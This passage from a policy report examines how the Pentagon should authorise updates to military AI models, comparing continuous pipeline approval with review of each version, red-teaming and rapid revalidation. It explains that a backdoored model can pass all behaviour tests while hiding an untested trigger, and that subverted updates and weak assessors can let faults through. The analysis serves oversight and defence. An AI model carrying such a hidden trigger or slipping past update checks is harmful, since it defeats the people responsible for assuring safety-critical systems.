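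Behaviour tests can still miss a backdoor, so some changes should trigger a full review even if their measured effect is small. A new base model, new training code or a new supplier gives somebody wide influence over the weights. Data from a new compartment can change who may use the model, and a new mission changes the harm that an error could do. A new combination of approved parts also needs testing, as explained earlier. None of the published rules clearly requires this, so assessors could pass Team D's adapter on version 2 without testing the two together, because they had already approved each one.

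### Approve the pipeline or review each version?

Supporters of continuous approval want officials to authorise the way a team develops and tests software, and then let the team release updates without asking again. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained this kind of approval in 2018. In 2024 the Pentagon published department-wide criteria for these approvals, including continuous monitoring and active defence against intruders.

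Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, argued that an ordinary authorisation is "a snapshot in time", while software changes with every patch. The DoD CIO's memorandum *DoD Commercial-Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Information and Communications Technology Supply Chain Risk Management* (2025) likewise says that current authorisation processes often hinder rapid deployment. In 2026 Hegseth said that the Pentagon now treats such barriers as operational risks. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that critical software corrections had sat waiting for approval, and believed that the faulty software had caused civilian deaths. This is one person's account, and Carroll does not identify the incident.

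The number of reviews is also a practical problem. Some authorising officials are responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff. An official who spent one day a year on each of 200 systems would use most of a working year before reviewing any updates.

By contrast, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued in *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI models used in defence should meet the same established assurance standards as other safety-critical systems. They fear that talk of an arms race is lowering those standards. Emil Michael's warning about subverted updates, described earlier, also supports checking each new version.

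The disagreement depends partly on how well automated tests can detect a bad update. Engineers can often write a test for each thing ordinary software should do, but a model can pass all its tests and still contain a trigger that nobody thought to try. An official who approves the pipeline in advance is therefore trusting everyone who can contribute to it. In July 2025 DoD was still working out the criteria for continuous approval of AI systems, and it would be reasonable to make them stricter than those for other software.

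Repeated review also helps only if the reviewers can find the fault. Carroll describes assessors who ask for irrelevant hardware documents when a system runs in the cloud, and warns that few assessors have the skills to examine a model's training data. A second review by the same people may add months and detect nothing. To avoid such delays, teams may save up their changes and submit them together, which makes it harder to find the one that caused a fault.

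As a compromise, Carroll proposes that officials publish a short list of critical controls and require only those before approval. AI "red teams", automated attackers working for the defenders, would then test the system continuously in place of much of the remaining paperwork. Other military units would normally accept the first approval, except for systems such as nuclear command and control. Carroll rejects an earlier suggestion by the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, to skip compliance checks before authorisation, arguing that a fine cannot undo the exposure of sensitive data.

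The plan would work better for the computers around a model than for the model itself. An automated attacker can try thousands of ways into a network and see which ones work. Finding a backdoor in a model is much harder, as TrojAI's results showed. Red teams would still help detect leaks, weak permissions and unsafe model files.

Another possible compromise is rapid revalidation, a term from the House subcommittee's May 2026 text. The Pentagon would have to set risk-based requirements for quickly rechecking autonomous weapons and AI that influences decisions about the use of force. For a shared detector, this could mean automatically comparing each changed version with the last fully assessed one, and having specialists review it within days if the change affects the base model, the training code or the mission.
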